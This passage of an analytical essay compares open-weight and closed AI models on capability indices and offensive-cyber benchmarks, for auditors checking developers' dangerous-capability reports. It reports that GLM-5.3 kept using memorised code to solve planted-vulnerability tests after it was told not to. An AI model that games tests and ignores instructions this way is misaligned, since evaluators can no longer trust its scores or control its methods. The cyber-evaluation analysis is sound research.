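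The ECI results also suggest that secrecy is only part of the explanation. The index relies largely on public benchmarks, yet in the September data DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, a level that closed models first reached with GPT-5. That backward lag of 8.5 months is close to CAISI's estimate. Epoch AI's published average lag was shorter, partly because its rule was lenient and partly because Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, was stronger than DeepSeek's.

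Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which also combines benchmarks, gives a very different result for the same model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used that index to match DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is only 2.2 months older. For GLM-5.2, the lag was 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.9 on the ECI. Doubling every Artificial Analysis lag would not correct for the difference, because the Intelligence Index sometimes gives the longer lag. For DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, it gives 9.8 months and the ECI gives 3.5.

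Ihle's comparison gives broader evidence that open-weight models trail further on private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the study measured how long open-weight models took to pass a given score after a closed model first did. The typical lag was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see, deliberately or by training on similar tasks. Poor hosting could also explain some of the difference, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the model's developer, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model look weaker than it is. An auditor who runs the weights directly can avoid that problem.

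The newsletter Interconnects presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the top American companies do, because they want to appear close behind, but it considers their models strong and calls it naive to credit their standing to overfitting alone. The gap can also depend heavily on the test, as Kimi K3's results show. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 beat every closed model on a public ranking of web-design code based on human preferences. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

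Open-weight models may also lag further behind in skills that few developers train for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag in cyber skills was similar.

The index gap is probably wider than it looks, because public and private results differ. Four extra months at 14 points a year is nearly 5 points, which would turn a gap of 8 into almost 13. The correction should be smaller than that, because the ECI already includes some private benchmarks, such as WeirdML. An auditor could reduce the problem by building the index from held-out tests, as CAISI partly does, but would then have fewer scores to work with.

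### The gap on the day a report appears

An average gap is of limited use to an auditor checking a report about one closed model. The auditor needs to know how far that model is above the strongest open-weight model when the developer publishes the closed model's score. The table shows this gap immediately after each release in the first half of 2026, comparing the best released closed model with the best released open-weight model in two editions of the ECI.

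| Date in 2026 | Release | Gap, May edition | Gap, September edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex (closed) | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| April 7 | GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| April 20 | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | – | 11.5 |

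The gap widens with each closed release and narrows with each open-weight one. Developers tend to publish dangerous-capability scores when they release a model, so the auditor usually has to work just after the gap has widened. When Anthropic released Fable 5, an auditor would have had to extend the curve by 11.5 points. Five weeks later, in July, Kimi K3, with a September score of 157.3, cut that distance to 5.2 points.

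The measured gap also depends on the edition of the index. The gap for April 23 was 7.8 points in the May edition and 10.7 in the September edition, for the same models. As more benchmark results came in, GPT-5.5 Pro's estimate rose by 2.4 points and K2.6's fell by 0.6. New closed models have few results at first, so an auditor who checks a report in its first week may misjudge by several points how far the curve must be extrapolated.

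A lag in months does not capture jumps in closed models' capability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and Raschka found it level on the Progress Index with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 did not affect the lag, since the backward lag is counted from the date closed models first reached K3.1 Pro's level.

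The index gap, by contrast, grew immediately. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter gave Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. That score was about 6 points above the trend line Epoch AI had fitted in September, at the top of the 90% prediction interval. Fable 5.2 also led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

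Kimi K3 has the highest ECI score of any open-weight model in the September data, 157.3, which is almost 17 points below Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro should be much closer. On the Progress Index, no closed model matched its score before Fable 5.1. If the ECI ranks these models in the same order, K3.1 Pro would score above Fable 5's 162.5 and no higher than the old record of 169, which would put it between 5 and 11.5 points below Fable 5.2. A gap in the upper half of that range seems more likely to me, because Artificial Analysis's measures have recently placed open-weight models closer to the frontier than the ECI has. Converting the 69-day lag on the day of Fable 5.2's release into ECI points would have given a gap of less than 3 points.

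An auditor may not be able to use the strongest open-weight model. Companies sometimes announce a model before they publish its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Running K3 is also expensive, since its files take up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's suggested setup has at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below, as Tom's Hardware reported. An auditor on a small budget can pay a hosting company to run K3, but will find fine-tuning it harder. If the calibration set includes only models that the auditor can fine-tune, the strongest of them may be well below the best open-weight model.

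Open-weight models trail furthest behind models that developers have tested but not released. When OpenAI announced its concerns about GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, the best released model on the ECI was still Fable 5, about 5 points above Kimi K3. Astra was on public leaderboards by September 11 and later scored 169. Anyone using K3 to check the August announcement would therefore have had to extrapolate across nearly 12 points, assuming that the version OpenAI tested was as capable as the one it released. Outsiders could not have known the size of that gap in August, because an unreleased model has no public benchmark scores from which to place it on the index. At the frontier's usual pace, the gap grows by about 1.2 points for each month that a private model is ahead of the public ones.

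## Which open-weight releases came closest to the frontier

None of the open-weight models in the table below overtook the best closed model on a broad capability index. Llama 3.1 405B had the smallest gap in index points, at about 1 ECI point below the best closed model in July 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag in days, matching a 64-day-old closed model on the Progress Index.

The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, or the September edition where starred. All lags are backward lags, counted to the day the developer published the weights. The Progress Index lags are Raschka's, and the closed models in brackets were identified by release date. The last column shows how far the top of the calibration range moves, in ECI points, if an auditor adds every open-weight model as it appears.

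| Open-weight model | ECI | First closed model at that ECI level | Points below best closed model | Progress Index lag | Top of calibration range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33 days | 1.0 | 71 days (GPT-4o) | Up 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.9 | o1, 34 days | 3.0 | 130 days (o1-preview) | Up 6.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 139.7 | o1, 133 days | 7.5 | – | No change |
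| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 145.8 | o3, 100 days | 1.6 | – | Up 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 140.8 | o1, 231 days | 6.6 | – | No change |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 145.6 | o3, 204 days | 4.6 | – | No change |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 149.2* | GPT-5, 260 days | 12.5* | – | No change |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | – | Gemini 3 Pro, 210 days* | – | – | Probably up |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3* | GPT-5.4 Pro, 144 days | 5.2* | 95 days (GPT-5.5) | Up by as much as 6.3 |
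| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | – | – | – | 64 days (Fable 5.1) | Up |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | – | – | – | 175 days (Fable 5) | No change |

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. Its ECI of 129.05 is almost the same as GPT-4o's (128.91) and just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (130.00). Because Llama scores slightly above GPT-4o, its ECI lag is measured from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is 33 days. On the Progress Index, GPT-4o had already reached Llama's level, so the lag is measured from GPT-4o's release and is 71 days. Epoch AI's margin of error for Llama runs from 126.5 to 133.6, so I wouldn't treat the difference between the two lags as meaningful.

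That summer, an auditor with Llama in the calibration set could have checked any released closed model almost without extrapolating. This remained true for 51 days, until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12. These models reasoned at length before answering, and the gap jumped to 7.6 points.

Llama got so close partly because the closed frontier had slowed down. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. Llama was less close in the paper's own comparison, though. It averaged 86 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on four tests from that period, which covered school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and general knowledge. DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o on the same tests in December 2024, with 94.1.

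DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025. On the ECI it scores about 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below the full version of o1, which had come out 34 days earlier. R1 raised the top of the calibration range by 6.7 points, the largest rise in the table. The gap stayed at 3 points for nine weeks, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro widened it to 5.2.

### The releases of 2025

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, scored 0.1 points below R1. A reasoning version of the same model did much better in July. It scored 145.8, 1.6 points below xAI's Grok 4, then the best closed model on the ECI. That gap is the second-smallest in the table, and it lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

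The July Qwen model was one of the year's best calibration points, but an auditor who waited for headlines would have missed it, because hardly anyone seems to have treated it as a turning point. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, lists ten moments since R1 that could have revived the idea of China catching up. The list includes three Kimi models and several from DeepSeek but no Qwen model.

Kimi K2, also released that July, is missing from the table because the claim that it was close to the frontier rested on individual benchmarks. It solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, just behind Claude Sonnet 4 and well ahead of GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Neither closed model was at the frontier. On the ECI, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 142.6 and GPT-4.1 scores 137.6, while o3, available since April, scores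 147.3.

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored 140.8, which was 5 points below the July Qwen model and a level that closed models had reached with o1 almost eight months earlier. It added a calibration point within the range that open models already covered. Most open-weight releases don't extend that range. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, only 23 beat every earlier one.

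A point inside the range still helps, because it shows how far models scatter around the curve. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the hacking exercises in Cybench and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40.0%, although K2 Thinking scores 4.8 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An auditor who saw that reversal would know not to treat a shortfall of a few percentage points as suspicious. However, gpt-oss's ECI score is uncertain, with Epoch AI's interval running from 135.3 to 148.0.

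Moonshot released K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. Moonshot's comparison chart showed the model ahead of GPT-5 on some coding and tool-use tests, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reported. On the ECI, K2 Thinking is 4.4 points below GPT-5 and level with the July Qwen model. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release and an advance on earlier open-weight models, but CAISI's comparison table includes no Qwen model. CAISI found only a modest improvement even over DeepSeek V3.1.

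Moonshot reported 71.3% for K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI ran the same test with its own setup and got 56.2% for K2 Thinking and 63.0% for GPT-5. K2 Thinking's score differed by 15 points depending on who tested it, so comparing a developer's figure for one model with an outsider's figure for another can misstate the gap by that much. K2 Thinking was 4.6 points below the best closed model for 12 days, until Gemini 3 Pro widened the gap to almost 8.

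### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, the day after GPT-5.5 came out. It scored 12.5 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, the widest gap in the table. It also scored below Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, so it added a data point within the range that open-weight models already covered.

GLM-5.2, released on June 16, was stronger, but the more careful comparisons still put it about six months behind the frontier. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, released in December. Cloutier and colleagues found that it passed GPT-5.2 on their tests of longer tasks six months after that model's release. On the ECI, it was nearly seven months behind. Reuters, however, reported that its benchmark results undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest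 open AI model*.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open-weight model, scored 43.8%, so GLM-5.2 was no advance on this test. Overall, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for 41 days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

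### Kimi K3 and the coding leaderboard

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own services. Around July 19, the model ranked first on Code Arena, which Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes as a public leaderboard for generated web interfaces. Axios wrote that China had "just erased America's AI lead." thezvi called this wrong and said the article relied on the Arena ranking alone.

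K3 ranked first among all models at one task, building web pages that people liked. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers many tasks. It scored 57, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own results, K3 came first in about 7 of 35 tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

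K3 matched two older closed models, GPT-5.5 (released in April) on the Progress Index and GPT-5.4 Pro (released in March) on the ECI. Fable 5 still scored 5.2 ECI points higher than K3. *On Kimi K3* guesses that the model trailed the closed frontier by at least four months and most likely six.

Only K3's position on the broad index matters for the four-step check, because it determines how far the calibration range extends. K3's rank in web design would matter to an auditor only if the dangerous-capability test tested web design skills.

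A small set of benchmarks can mislead, just as a single leaderboard can. When Cloutier and colleagues averaged scores on four tests of software engineering, research and office work, K3 came out ahead of Fable 5, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better products but mostly to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones.

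K3 extended the calibration range more than any other open-weight release of 2026 with a published ECI. It raised the top of the range by 6.3 points over K2.6, or somewhat less if GLM-5.2 had already raised it. Moonshot announced K3 before releasing the weights, which it promised by July 27, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, confirmed that they appeared that day. The table therefore gives an ECI lag of 144 days, or 4.7 months, while using the announcement date gives 4.4 months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within 36 days of the weights appearing.

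### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, and The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the company planned to publish the weights by November 4. On November 4, Moonshot announced on X that the weights were available on Hugging Face, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Some Chinese coverage gives the date as November 5, probably because of the time difference.

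Moonshot's benchmark table, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduced, shows how uneven the model is:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 70.0 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Diamond subset | 39.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
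| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |

Agent Arena, which ranks models by how people respond to them during real work, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall after more than 17,500 sessions, IT之家 reported. That is a weaker result than those in the first two rows, which alone would suggest that K3.1 Pro had reached the frontier.

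According to Raschka's figures for December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Fable 5.2 came out five days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, which changed K3.1 Pro's position relative to the best closed model. K3.1 Pro almost certainly extends the calibration range for general capability, but it is a less reliable data point for extrapolating hacking ability because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training.

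Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, scored 323. Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier, and K3.1 Pro was already 14 points higher, so Ergo falls within the existing range of scores. It is still worth testing because the other open-weight models near the top are Chinese, and adding a recent American model to the calibration set would give an auditor some idea of whether the curve depends on where developers work.

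### Why the measures disagree about the closest release

Which release came closest depends on the measure. It was Llama 3.1 405B on the ECI and K3.1 Pro by Progress Index lag. yaroslavvb found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag on record, at 2.2 months. An analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong found that the gap was smallest around R1.

K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier than Llama in days but further away in points, because closed models were improving faster by 2026. The best closed model's ECI rose from 126 to 130 between March 2023 and June 2024, or about 0.3 points a month. Between June and November 2026, it rose from 162.5 to 174, or about 2.3 points a month. At those rates, Llama's 71-day lag equals less than 1 point, while K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag equals nearly 5.

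V4 Pro's lag is short because yaroslavvb matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was recent but not the strongest closed model available. As yaroslavvb warns, matching such a model is not the same as reaching the frontier. For example, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with 51 on the Intelligence Index, but Fable 5 had already scored 60. The index also applies today's hard benchmarks to old models, which makes the oldest scores low and their order unreliable.

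The ECI partly supports the LessWrong finding about R1. Before R1, the best open-weight model was 9.7 points below o1. R1 cut the gap to 3.0 points, where it stayed for 64 days, the longest period with a gap of 3 points or less among the releases in the table. Llama and the July Qwen model came closer, but only for 51 and 13 days.

R1 also had good timing. According to thezvi, DeepSeek released it as soon as it was usable, just before a series of American releases. Developers had only recently begun to train models to reason, and this training still took little enough compute that a company with fewer chips could keep up. But Cloutier and colleagues found R1 well behind o1, by 12.1 points on their reasoning tests, and open-weight models did not close that gap until May 2025.

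Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless think open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. The lag was 8.5 months for o1-preview and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, and they conclude that it halves with each era.

I'm not convinced the halving is a trend, since it rests on three eras and depends heavily on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Catching the first closed model of an era is also weak evidence of how close open-weight models are to the current frontier. When an updated R1 closed the gap with o1 in May 2025, o3 was already 5 ECI points above it.

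Over the whole period, the best open-weight ECI rose by about 28 points, from Llama's 129 to K3's 157. The best closed score rose by about 32, from 130 to Fable 5's 162.5. Open-weight releases therefore raised the upper end of the calibration range almost as fast as the frontier rose, but they did not close the gap.

### The cost of testing the largest models

The most capable open-weight models have grown sevenfold in two years, from 405 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 to 1 trillion in Kimi K2 and 2.8 trillion in K3. Few outside testers own the 64 or more linked AI chips that Moonshot AI recommends for K3. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* predicts that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer K3 at scale.

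To evaluate GLM-5.2, CAISI rented the hardware and reproduced some of the developer's published scores, as it had for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This time, it reproduced the scores partly to check that using a compressed version of the model had not hurt performance. A less well-funded tester, such as a university group, could follow the same procedure with a smaller model but would struggle to pay for it with K3.

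Paying for K3 by the token is affordable. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million for input its servers have recently processed, and $15 per million for output. The company reports that more than 90% of input in coding work qualifies for the lower price. A 100-million-token attack attempt would cost $57 if it were all input and 90% qualified, and more if some of it were output. AISI estimated $46 for the same attempt with GLM-5.2. But K3 is no longer much cheaper than closed models. The Decoder reports an average cost of $0.94 per benchmark task, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol.

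An auditor who pays Moonshot by the token gives up much of the benefit of open weights, but an independent host or tester can easily set K3 up wrongly. The testing software needs to send all of K3's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and Moonshot warns that the output may otherwise become highly unstable. A tester who overlooked this would record too low a score for the most important model in the calibration set.

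Fine-tuning needs the most memory. Training every parameter with a common method takes about 12 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for the direction in which to adjust it, and eight for running averages that steady the training. For K3, that comes to about 34 terabytes, more than twenty times the size of the published files. Methods that need less memory train only a small number of added parameters, but the auditor still has to load the whole model.

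## The lag in cyber and biological capability

How far the auditor has to extend the curve along the index depends on the gap in general capability. Open-weight models' scores on the dangerous-capability test determine how much of the curve the auditor has already seen. In cyber, most published lags fall between four and seven months, and the longer lags tend to come from tests with many steps that depend on earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for biology.

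CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gives open-weight scores on two cyber tests. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and counts how many of 16 markers of control each exploit reaches. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the set of 285 hacking challenges described earlier.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds divided by GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
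| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 3.7 |

GLM-5.2 scored below 50% on both tests, so an auditor whose strongest calibration model was GLM-5.2 would not have seen either curve pass its midpoint. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, and its odds of success were almost five times GLM-5.2's. How far the auditor would have to extrapolate also depends on the test. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are nearly level on ExploitBench but 22 percentage points apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

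### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on long simulated attacks. The short tasks covered areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen need technical training but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for earlier closed models with similar average success.

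GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, where eight tasks with five attempts each give only 40 results. A score near 50% at that level has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the attempts are independent, and about 18 if a model always solves or always fails a given task.

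For the long attacks, AISI used simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from these runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

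DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this range than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber. It therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months for the two models.

AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The short-task results show that the lag has clearly narrowed since then, but the range results don't, because lags of seven months or slightly more are within the earlier six-to-ten-month interval.

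AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few, but an auditor may need them more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. Short tasks therefore no longer separate the strongest closed models well. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. An auditor would have to extrapolate from a model that stalls about a third of the way through the attack to models that sometimes complete it.

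AISI did not attempt any special elicitation, so the true lags may be slightly shorter. On the short tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models would look better at equal cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so a tester could make 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

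### What the lag means in task length

A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a stated reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

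These ratios don't depend much on which models AISI included. AISI found that the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, so the ratios understate how far ahead those two models were.

Lyptus Research estimated time horizons for a wider range of models. Its 291 tasks ranged from writing shell commands to attacking real software, and ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the closed frontier's time horizon had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 was about one doubling behind. GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours,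 so GLM-5's would be roughly an hour and a half.

The token budget had a larger effect than the lag. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. If an auditor tested open-weight models with 2 million tokens and the developer tested its closed model with 10 million, the auditor would predict far too low a score for the closed model and could easily miss that the developer had understated its result.

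### GLM-5.3 and the Cyber ECI

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had used practice on cyber tasks to train the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the Cyber ECI, with a score matching that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

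Counting back from August gives January or February 2026. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February, and AISI had already found that GLM-5.2 matched both models on its short tasks. So either GLM-5.3 was hardly better than GLM-5.2, or the Cyber ECI places open-weight models lower than AISI's short tasks do.

Results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage attacks, suggest that GLM-5.3 was a real improvement over GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios, though it often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar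 progression about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

GLM-5.3 also gives an auditor the first usable open-weight score on CyScenarioBench. That score counts scenarios solved at least once, a more generous rule than the single-attempt rate behind Mythos 5's 36.7%, so the two are not directly comparable. GLM-5.3's single-attempt rate would be 23% if it solved three scenarios every time and the other ten never, but it could be much lower.

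GLM-5.3 shows no lag on CyberGym, which tests whether models can crash software using known vulnerabilities. Axios reported that it scored 84.5%, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 from June. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so a lead there is weak evidence about performance on harder tasks.

Tests built on public code partly measure a model's familiarity with that code. Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, which a model can do by comparing the altered program with the original it remembers. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing memorised code, but the model repeatedly did it anyway, so auditors can't rely on instructions to remove the effect.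 Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, but if they do so at a different rate from open-weight models, a curve fitted to open-weight scores will mispredict closed models' scores.

GLM-5.3's special training also complicates calibration. Because it was trained on hacking, it will probably score above other models with the same general capability, so including it would raise the curve near its upper end. Including Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably lower the curve, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training. There are so few open-weight models near the top that the slope could depend heavily on which of these two the auditor includes.

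### Why CAISI and Epoch AI seem to disagree

CAISI finds that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in cyber than in general capability. Epoch AI's published figures suggest the opposite:

| Source | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 6 months (GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2) | 4 months (GLM-5.2, level with Opus 4.6) |
| Epoch AI | 4 months (average, January to May 2026) | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |

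Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of lag. Epoch AI's general lag of four months uses the generous rule described earlier. The stricter rule gives six months, and GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on the ECI in September. If the cyber figure uses a strict rule, Epoch AI's general and cyber lags are about equal, and its general lag for GLM-5.2 is close to CAISI's.

CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag in cyber and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months concern different models released at different times. Opus 4.6 was four months old when GLM-5.2 came out, and almost seven months old when GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August. An open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6 would therefore have had a longer lag if it came out at the end of August than if it came out with GLM-5.2.

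The lag is also harder to measure because closed models' cyber skills jumped in April. If GLM-5.3 fell between the February models and Mythos Preview, the lag is six to seven months counting from February, or between four and five counting from Mythos Preview's release on April 7. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes Mythos, and the two models may not be equally good at building exploits.

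The benchmarks also differ. CAISI's cyber estimate combines ExploitBench and CTF-Archive with the older Cybench and CVE-Bench, and includes no cyber range. Epoch AI says its June version of the Cyber ECI included both of AISI's ranges and CyScenarioBench. Open-weight models do worse on long attacks, so adding tests of long attacks should lengthen the measured lag.

Both of CAISI's current cyber benchmarks are public, but its general estimate includes PortBench, the unpublished software test on which GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. In Ihle's comparison, lags were longer on private benchmarks, so including PortBench could make CAISI's general lag look longer than its cyber lag even if the two were equal.

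Differences in token budgets are harder to assess. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per attempt on CTF-Archive, counting output in full, distinct input at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at 2%. A model that wrote 300,000 tokens and read the same 1 million input tokens twenty times would use 930,000 weighted tokens, so CAISI's limit is not necessarily tighter than AISI's 2.5 million. AISI's matches on short tasks also held when the limit was twenty times higher, so token budgets are probably not the main cause, at least for those tasks.

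The software around a model can also affect its results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that in a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and tied some closed set-ups, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's own tools solved 35. Because both the model and the tools differed, the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from Claude.

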